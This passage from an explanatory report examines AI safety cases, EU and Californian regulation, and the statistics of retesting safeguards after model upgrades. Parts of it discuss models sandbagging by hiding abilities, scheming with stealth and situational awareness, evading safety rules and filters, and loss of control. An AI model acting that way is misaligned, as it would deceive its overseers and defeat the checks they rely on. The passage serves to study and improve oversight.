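The model might be harmless even if one of the steps is wrong, so 74% is the minimum confidence in the claim, not an estimate of it. It is still much lower than the 95% confidence in each step.

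### Replacing the model

Now suppose the developer replaces the model with a stronger one, and non-experts who use it solve 31 challenges in the first set and 24 in the second. Both scores are above the limit and above what apprentices manage without AI. The claim about infrastructure attacks is therefore no longer supported. Neither is the claim about conventional attacks, which needs every scenario to pass, nor the top claim, because the whole argument fails if one branch does.

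Much of the work behind the case survives, as the table shows.

| Part of the case | Use with the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Attack scenario | Still relevant, but other scenarios may now matter more |
| Scores of people without the model | Mostly reusable |
| Challenge sets | Reusable until models solve nearly all of them |
| Test results | None; the developer has to run the tests again |
| Evidence that testers drew out full ability | Little, since new tools and prompts may work better |
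| Evidence against sandbagging | Little, since it concerned a less capable model |
| Monitoring and emergency plans | Reusable, if they are fast enough for a more capable model |

A less obvious problem arises when the stronger model passes. Say its best score is 14. The old model's best was 10, so an attacker with cleverer prompts would have needed to gain more than five challenges to cross the limit, and now needs only two. The old evidence against sandbagging is also weaker. Goemans and colleagues expect extra training to expose a model that hides its abilities, unless those abilities have jumped suddenly. If the developer's confidence in those two assumptions drops to 60% each, the chance that all six hold becomes:

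0.95⁴ × 0.60² ≈ 0.29

The minimum confidence falls from 74% to 29%, although the new model passed every test.

A developer that can no longer make an inability argument, which holds that the model is incapable of causing the harm, has to restrict the model or make a different kind of argument. A control argument holds that safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model would not cause it even though it could. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to serve only early safety cases, because capabilities would eventually cross any dangerous threshold. They also warned that methods for making the alternative arguments were not well established, and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them. Developers now need these alternatives for cybersecurity risks. Given Anthropic's warning about misuse, a safety case for Fable 5.2 would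 have to depend on its filters and on limits on who can use it.

Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has a related weakness. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would take both the stealth of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness," an understanding of its own circumstances and oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that situational awareness, and some of the abilities that underlie stealth, make an AI product more useful. DeepMind is therefore working to add capabilities that would undermine its argument. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind explain what behavior would show that the case had become invalid.

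A developer can prepare for change by building an allowance for it into the safety case's scope. In their example, Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new case. This handles steady improvement to one model, but a new model may exceed the margin from the start.

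Barrett and colleagues took a different approach with RobotCorp. Their top claim covers the coding agent and any updates to it over the three months, but the part of the argument about human and automated checks on its code applies only to a particular combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose changes to the product's code, not add them itself, until the new combination passes the tests. This limits what the untested system can do, but it does not make the old evidence valid for that system.

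### The argument for flexibility

Supporters think the flexibility of safety cases suits AI particularly well. A rule requiring a specific cybersecurity test would become outdated when models learned to pass it or attackers changed their methods, and changing a rule can take years. With a safety case, the goal of no unacceptable cyber risk can stay the same while the developer switches from arguing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities to arguing that its safeguards are adequate. Buhl and colleagues add that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and that a goal gives developers a reason to invent better safety measures, whereas a rule would only reward compliance.

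Buhl and colleagues also list drawbacks of safety cases. Reviewing a safety case takes judgment, so regulators may treat similar systems differently. The documents can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator has been too lenient. Developers also pay more and have less legal certainty. Buhl and colleagues still conclude that safety cases are the better choice for the most advanced AI, because it changes quickly, experts disagree about which precautions are enough, and a handful of wealthy companies can bear the cost. As AI becomes more capable, regulators could write precise rules for older levels of capability.

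The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research program on safety cases in 2024 for similar reasons. It noted that developers take different approaches to safety, and that the evidence needed to trust a safeguard changes as models improve. It also said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and that experience with weaker models would help but not be enough. Its researchers planned to write "sketches," partial cases with many guessed details, so that others could find flaws in the arguments before they were needed.

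Although safety cases are flexible, reviewers still have to judge whether each new argument is good enough, and that takes time. Six people spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case, which is longer than the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A full-time team could do the same work in about three weeks, but this review covered only one type of risk and the reviewers had little contact with the developer.

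### Updating a safety case while the system is in use

A conventional safety case describes how engineers expect a system to behave. Engineers have proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which they would keep checking against the system's actual behavior. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term. Later researchers attach safety performance indicators to individual claims. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, and crossing the limit suggests that the claim is false. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires these indicators.

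When a limit is crossed, the engineers should trace which claims depend on what changed. *ACCESS* (2024) treats this as a central part of maintaining a safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists three more tasks: working out how the risk has changed, deciding which safeguards (if any) the operator may relax, and changing both the system and its safety case so that they still match.

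*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an earlier approach in which engineers count events during operation, use the counts to revise the probabilities they started with, and recalculate the overall risk. An invented AI filter shows how this might work. Suppose a safety case for a model with dangerous cyber abilities assumes that its filter misses no more than 0.5% of requests for help with an attack. Before release, the filter missed 2 of 1,000 test requests. A month later, testers using newer tricks get 9 of 1,000 past it. Combining the results gives:

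(2 + 9) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.55%

This is over the limit, so the developer has to revisit the claim. But if the developer had run ten times as many tests before release, with the same 0.2% miss rate, the combined figure would be:

(20 + 9) / (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.26%

No alarm would sound, even though the latest tests suggest that the filter now misses nearly 1% of attacks. Pooling old and new evidence makes sense for diesel generators, which fail in much the same way from year to year. But when attackers learn, a large stock of old evidence delays the warning, so the developer should give recent results more weight.

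Monitoring also detects some changes too late. It detects gradual drift well in something the engineers chose to measure, but a new model can change a lot at once, and indicators based on real use would show this only after people had the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a novel attack could do its damage faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can no longer withdraw it.

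Habli and colleagues' BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument divides a safety case into connected modules. The top module concerns ethics, including whether the people who bear the risks also share in the benefits. The modules below it cover the whole system in its setting, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure, and then the AI models inside that system. Habli and colleagues think much work on frontier AI considers a model's capabilities in isolation, even though harm also depends on how people use the model and what surrounds it.

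A modular safety case should make it easier to replace a model, at least when the model's job is narrow. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. Its safety requirements include identifying 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and raising no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. An engineer who installed a better detector could test it against the same requirements and keep most of the argument. A general-purpose model is harder to replace because a stronger version may be able to do harm that none of the existing requirements cover, so the engineer would have to revisit the list of hazards as well as the tests.

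### Bias and paperwork

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made one of the best-known criticisms of safety cases. She warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She preferred analysis that looks for ways a system could be unsafe.

A British military accident strengthened this criticism. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for about 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. AI developers have no 30-year record, but they may be tempted to assume their systems are safe because a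 run of recent releases has not caused a catastrophe.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry, which has also had trouble with paperwork. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended to the British prime minister that safety cases become documents for the operators' own use again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval." The UK government has accepted the principle of all 47 of its recommendations.

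Defenders of safety cases reply that a safety case is supposed to be more than a document. Habli and colleagues accept that the method can turn into bureaucracy, but blame organizations that adopt the paperwork without the way of thinking behind it. Independent review is the usual remedy for bias, and it found problems in DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labeled its evidence "threat modelling and examples," but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They also found counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

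The reviewers could not establish some basic facts, such as whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Reviewers can find weaknesses in an argument themselves, but they depend on the developer for missing information like this.

Barrett and colleagues worry that speed and automation make the problem worse. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Companies now write these documents under time pressure, and an AI system can produce a coherent argument that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They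 have devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

### How writing a safety case affects researchers

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applies the worry about bias to AI companies. He expects that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety would distort their thinking, especially because the company would probably carry on even if they failed to make a good case. He wants companies to instead publish risk reports, which gather the strongest evidence for and against the model's safety.

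Greenblatt also considers the best reply to his view, which is that AI companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for bad news. Missing evidence is a reason to stop if companies have to prove safety, but it looks like permission to go ahead if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that a poor safety case would be enough to make anyone act. As a compromise, he proposes including a safety case in the risk report, where other people can criticize it. His disagreement with supporters of safety cases is therefore partly about politics, since they expect a failed safety case to stop a release and he mostly does not.

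### Safety from design to retirement

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. It records which hazards they found, what they changed as a result and who accepted the remaining risk. According to Feakins and colleagues, most AI safety cases justify a finished product on the grounds that the developer tested it and found no serious problem. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence.

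Feakins and colleagues think this undermines the main reason for borrowing the method. AI researchers cite its long use in dangerous industries, but that history is relevant only if they also borrow the practices that went with it. The criticism also applies to Goemans and colleagues' template, in which the claim about novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Greenblatt wants researchers to gather evidence instead of defending a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires people to gather evidence of risk throughout development.

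The criticism is fair to most of the published AI examples, but less so to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a case that developers begin during design and update after release. Following their advice might make a safety case last longer. If a developer removes information about biological weapons from its training data, that decision could also support the safety case for the next model, provided it uses the same data. Test results rarely carry over from one model to the next. But the comparison with engines is limited because nobody designs an AI model part by part, so good records of the data and the training method cannot replace tests of the finished model.

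### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favor the method, accept that robust evidence is lacking and that industries adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible. Buhl and colleagues also found little empirical evidence, though they report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective and that the method is a recognized best practice in the UK. Practitioners' opinions are some evidence, since practitioners see which problems come to light when someone has to write out the argument, but they may be biased because they have invested their careers in the method.

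*Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites two reasons for the lack of evidence, both from the safety researchers Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. It is hard to collect enough data to measure the effects of safety cases, and industries write them so differently that nobody can tell which features matter. In addition, British industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster, when they had other reasons to become more careful, so a later fall in accidents would not show that the safety cases were responsible. The Nimrod inquiry is strong evidence that a bad safety case can fail to prevent an accident, but it cannot show how many accidents good ones have prevented.

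## What can standards and fixed rules do when a technology moves faster than they are written?

In a safety case, developers choose their own argument and a reviewer has to judge it. A standard settles more of the argument in advance, which saves time and makes results easier to compare. But its writers have to know something that will still be true when others use it. How much they have to know depends on whether the rule specifies a design, a level of performance or a process.

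### Design, performance and process

US regulations require a reactor's most important safety systems to meet the single-failure criterion, meaning that each system must still work if any one of its components fails. Owners usually meet this design rule by installing duplicate equipment. Touzet and colleagues describe how analysts assume that a coolant pipe breaks at the same time as the worst single failure of a safety system, and then have to show that emergency cooling would still protect the core.

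The invented plant from the discussion of nuclear PRA would meet the criterion, because either of its two backup generators can run the pumps. It would also pass if each generator failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, and the criterion ignores the chance that one crew services both generators wrongly. But an inspector can check whether a plant meets the criterion from its design, without knowing any failure rates.

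A performance rule sets a result and lets engineers decide how to achieve it. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, applies to safety functions such as a sensor and valve that shut off gas when the pressure gets too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much the plant relies on it. The table gives the permitted failure rates, with separate columns for functions that operate at most once a year and those that operate more often or continuously.

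| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| **SIL 2** | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| **SIL 3** | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| **SIL 4** | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An engineer would need about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a shutoff valve fails less than once in 1,000 uses. By the same reasoning, a continuous function at SIL 4 would need 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate most of these figures from the records of individual components, as nuclear analysts do. Software does not wear out, so it has no comparable record, and IEC 61508 instead lists the development and testing methods that engineers should use for it at each SIL.

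The failure rates also hold only if nobody is choosing when the function has to work. The AI filter in the last section missed 2 of 1,000 test requests, which would put it in the range for SIL 2. But if the misses were independent, someone who sent it 500 differently worded requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

A process rule covers how an organization works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, audit itself and correct what it finds. Two companies can both comply and accept very different levels of risk, because the standard does not set an acceptable level. Standards can also differ in what they mean by "risk". Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which includes good effects, whereas the safety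 guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 is about harm to people. A company could therefore manage risks to its objectives well and still neglect harm to people.

Experts can write a design rule only if they know how the technology fails and expect later versions to resemble the present one. Reactor engineers could require backup cooling because every later reactor of that kind would need cooling too. Requiring AI developers to put a separate filter in front of their models would mean assuming that filters will still be good protection in a few years. A performance rule does not depend on how engineers build the product, but it does require an agreed way of counting failures and enough data to detect rare ones. A process rule requires the least knowledge of the technology because it is based on how organizations go wrong, for instance by leaving nobody in charge of a hazard. Experts can therefore write it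 early, but it gives the least assurance about the product.

Mature industries also use process rules. According to Touzet and colleagues, aviation relied mainly on fixed design requirements until the late 1990s. Regulators then found that these requirements did not prevent accidents caused by complex interactions between people, procedures and equipment. The International Civil Aviation Organization published its first manual on safety management in 2006. Safety management systems became an international requirement in 2013, but aircraft still have to meet strict design rules.

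### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be cheap to reverse if they proved wrong.

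Both halves of the dilemma may apply to frontier AI at once. Businesses build their work around a model, which makes the technology harder to give up, and a few months later they get a new version whose abilities nobody has studied for long. By contrast, people who depend on a reactor design for decades come to understand it better over that time.

A related complaint is that technology changes faster than legislators can respond. The usual reply is that general duties outlast specific rules. British employers have had a duty since 1974 to keep their workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable," and it applies equally well to a warehouse robot installed this year. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* similarly defends the EU's AI Act, arguing that a framework built on risks and objectives should stay relevant longer than a list of technologies.

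The history of the Act supports this only in part. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by level of risk, which for most of them depended on their intended use. Models that can be used for almost anything do not fit such a scheme, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). General laws can also contain specific numbers, which become outdated faster. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, as passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then two years later a model as able as one just above the threshold would need only a ninth as much computing and would fall well below it. The legislators foresaw this and told a state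 agency to recommend updates every year.

General duties also leave someone else to decide what they require in practice. British inspectors and courts have had 50 years to decide this for workplaces. The AI Act left much of this task to standards bodies.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Harmonized standards are supposed to supply the engineering detail. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

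The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The two bodies missed the deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline. This was August 2025 according to the European Parliament, but August 2026 according to slides published by the Council of the European Union. CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too, whichever date is correct.

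In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided on a faster procedure for developing standards, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If a draft does well in public consultation, they publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Critics said that this and a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus, according to the law firm CMS, and some of the drafters expected serious harm to standardization. Publishing first and fixing later, as companies do with software, may suit a fast-moving subject, but only if the revisions come quickly, because until then companies can use a flawed standard as evidence that they comply with the law.

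The first of the standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the rest were still in development a week later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that covers areas such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The first standard was therefore a process rule, which would be expected if process rules need the least knowledge of the technology, although the drafters also had earlier management standards to learn from.

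The process took 41 months from the first request to legal effect. Anthropic released its three models of 2026 about 11 weeks apart, and a developer keeping that pace would release about 16 models in 41 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the standards cover particular high-risk uses, not frontier models, and agreement among many countries and companies is slow in any field. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

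Legislators responded to the delay by postponing the deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on July 8, cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. It entered into force on July 27, six days before many high-risk requirements would have applied. These requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, a delay of a year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that legislators have only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems, which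 she considers excessive, remain in place.

The new law also treats stable and changing products differently. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally go on selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. As with the American rule on changes to reactors, much depends on what counts as significant. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a new version would be safer. Medical regulators reduce this problem by approving some software changes in advance.

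### What counts as "state of the art"?

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonized standards, but following it does not bring the same presumption of compliance. Developers who sign it must model their systems' risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are.

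Germany's nuclear law is a precedent for such wording. It required the precautions necessary under "the state of science and technology," and the Constitutional Court upheld it in a 1978 case about the Kalkar reactor. The court reasoned that writing a detailed level of safety into the statute would make it harder for safety to keep up with new knowledge. German regulators could ask an established body of reactor specialists what the phrase meant, but AI regulators have fewer specialists to ask, and many of them work for the developers. If all the leading companies used the same weak method, a regulator would need outside research to show that a better one existed.

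Vague wording already makes it harder to compare companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risk. They also give less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as wider access for trusted users. A regulator comparing two such evaluations may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

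The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, is gradually adding detail. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office met with the signatories on July 17, 2026, explained how data on real use should feed into risk assessments, and said that companies may invoke "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses let companies accept a danger because rival models already pose it. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) used practices from other safety-critical industries to interpret the Code's duty to divide up responsibility for risk, and added a checklist. Guidance can more easily be specific about who should manage a risk than about how to estimate it, because other industries have already tested ways to assign responsibility.

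Regulators could replace vague wording with precise rules as practices become established, much as Buhl and colleagues suggested for older levels of capability. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into "hard standards," which they consider too rigid. Their objection is weaker for practices that change slowly, such as how a company reports incidents or protects its model files.

### California's published frameworks

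SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law, like the EU's Code, largely leaves open how developers should assess the risks. Most developers build their frameworks around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed.

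Because each company chooses its own method, legislators do not have to amend the law whenever methods improve. Outsiders can read and criticize the companies' frameworks, and the state can hold each company to its own commitments. However, a company that commits to precise tests can be fined for skipping one, so a vague framework carries less legal risk. The European AI Office has more scope to challenge a poor method because it can check an assessment against the AI Act as well as the developer's own plan.

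### Fixed requirements in five industries

European and Californian rules for frontier AI mostly concern process. Older industries also have deterministic requirements, such as the single-failure criterion. Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors and concluded that all five combine such requirements with probability estimates.

| Sector | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
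| **Nuclear power** | Plants must withstand specified accidents | PRA of the whole plant |
| **Aviation** | Aircraft must climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
| **Finance** | Supervisors test banks against a set scenario, such as a severe recession | Estimates of likely losses |
| **US Navy submarines** | Engineers must produce verified evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use, for example on fires in new lithium-ion batteries |
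| **Cybersecurity** | Scores for how severe a known flaw is, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulations of financial loss |

Fixed requirements and probability estimates make up for each other's gaps. A bank might calculate that it has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. That figure doesn't measure how much it could lose on the other 5% of days, so supervisors also ask what would happen in a specified crisis. The submarine industry has the strictest fixed rules, and the Navy does not accept probabilities as grounds for certifying a submarine because nobody can verify them. But it does use them for new technologies that have no record of verified evidence.

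The comparison is weakest for cybersecurity, which is probably the sector most like frontier AI because attackers adapt and old data soon lose their value. A severity score helps a company decide which flaw to repair first, but it does not guarantee that any attack will fail. The five sectors therefore show that fixed requirements are common in dangerous industries, but not that anyone has found strong ones for a technology with intelligent opponents.

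### Can fixed requirements work for a system nobody fully understands?

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both parts, and that some harms would be so severe that their probability must be zero. But they believe AI is currently too opaque for deterministic guarantees. Besides the lack of a complete list of possible accidents, they point out that a model may find ways around a safety rule and that researchers cannot directly test some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system. They therefore call for urgent research on AI that engineers could prove safe.

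The demand for zero probability is stricter than what other industries require. An airliner must be able to climb after losing one engine, but it may still crash if it loses both. The requirement guarantees a good outcome only after one specified failure. Reactor designers also had an incomplete list of possible accidents, as Fukushima showed. Regulators can still require a test when the list is incomplete, although passing it proves less.

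A claim such as "this model will never help anyone build a bioweapon" is hard to prove because the model is opaque. An engineer would have to understand it thoroughly or try every possible request. But regulators can set fixed requirements for what surrounds the model. An inspector can check that a computer running an untested model has no network connection, that an AI agent cannot make a payment above $10,000 without a person's approval, or that no employee can copy the model's files alone. Inspectors can make these checks without understanding how the model works, just as engineers can apply the single-failure criterion without knowing why a generator might fail.

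Regulators could adapt the criterion itself, for example by requiring that no single safeguard failure lets an AI agent change a power grid's controls. The developer would then need at least two barriers, and the inspector would have to check whether they could fail together. Two filters built on the same model would be poor protection, because one trick might defeat both.

Such requirements work best when the danger comes from what an AI system can reach, and they help much less when it comes from what the system tells people. A developer cannot cut a public chatbot off from its users, so it has to rely on filters that screen each request and sometimes make mistakes. Even a physical or software barrier can fail if someone sets it up badly, and a more capable model may find a gap that its predecessor missed. Regulators could leave the rule about the power grid unchanged for years, but the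 developer would have to retest the barriers with each new model.

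## How much can a change in capability alter an earlier risk estimate?

A developer that has to retest its safeguards with every new model will want to know how many of the old results are still valid. If a safeguard has a record of use, the developer can make a first estimate with simple arithmetic.

### A record without failures

Suppose a safeguard has worked in n trials and has never failed. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the failure rate that would produce the record only 5% of the time:

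(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had done a procedure more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above 3%.

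The shutoff valve in the last section needed 3,000 trials without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. That bound holds only while the system and its use stay the same. If a new version replaces the old one, and an assessor judges that each old trial is worth only a tenth as much as a trial of the new version, the 3,000 trials count as 300 and the bound rises to 1 in 100. No failure has been observed, and the new version may even be better, but the assessor can no longer rule out a failure rate up to ten times the earlier bound.

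The table shows the same invented record with other weights.

| Weight of each old trial | Old trials count as | Upper bound on failure rate | New clean trials needed to get back to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,700 |
| 1% | 30 | About 1 in 10 | 2,970 |
| 0% | 0 | None | 3,000 |

Lowering the weight from 10% to zero makes the bound much worse but hardly changes the cost of retesting. If 3,000 trials are cheap, the developer should rerun them rather than argue about the weight. The weight matters most when retesting is slow, expensive or impossible.

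The rule also assumes that trials are independent, which they may not be, for instance if testers send a filter many versions of the same request. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several 3/n bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%, so a comparison between two systems can be wrong if an assessor uses the rule for only one of them.

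### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Retesting is impractical when the required failure rate is tiny. Critical systems on airliners, for example, are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

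Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would still be poor evidence of the rate.

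Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by fixing each bug they find, plotting how the failure rate falls and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because such rare bugs are slow to appear.

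Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

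Testers also cannot establish independence by running the versions for a long time. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. A tester who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli did find that testers could reach the same standard for a system that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. AI models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run many copies at once and test them much faster than people would use them. But testers also have to judge whether each output was correct, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than producing it. A biologist may need an hour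 to decide whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours is:

t / (t + s)

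After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there are only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the system has even odds of running for a million must essentially believe that before the test begins.

An assessor might believe that a new product will meet the standard because the developer's earlier products did. If all n of them succeeded and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing to meet the standard. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between pieces of software. They also warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad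 fix can do. They report that in some large systems, engineers eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

They recommended making small changes, keeping designs simple and avoiding heavy reliance on software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry already limited that reliance. Whatever the evidence, an analyst could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard with the four safety integrity levels, also recognizes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

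A few thousand trials can still measure the failure rates of many AI safeguards, at least until attackers find new methods. The 1993 arguments apply to claims about catastrophes, such as Buhl and colleagues' example of a yearly chance below one in 10 million. No amount of testing between two releases could support that figure without strong evidence from other sources.

### Who chooses the discount?

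Old results are one source of such evidence, and Bayesian methods can give them less than full weight. In a simple version, the assessor multiplies the old record by a weight w, between 0 and 1, and adds the new record to it:

estimated failure rate = (w × old failures + new failures) / (w × old trials + new trials)

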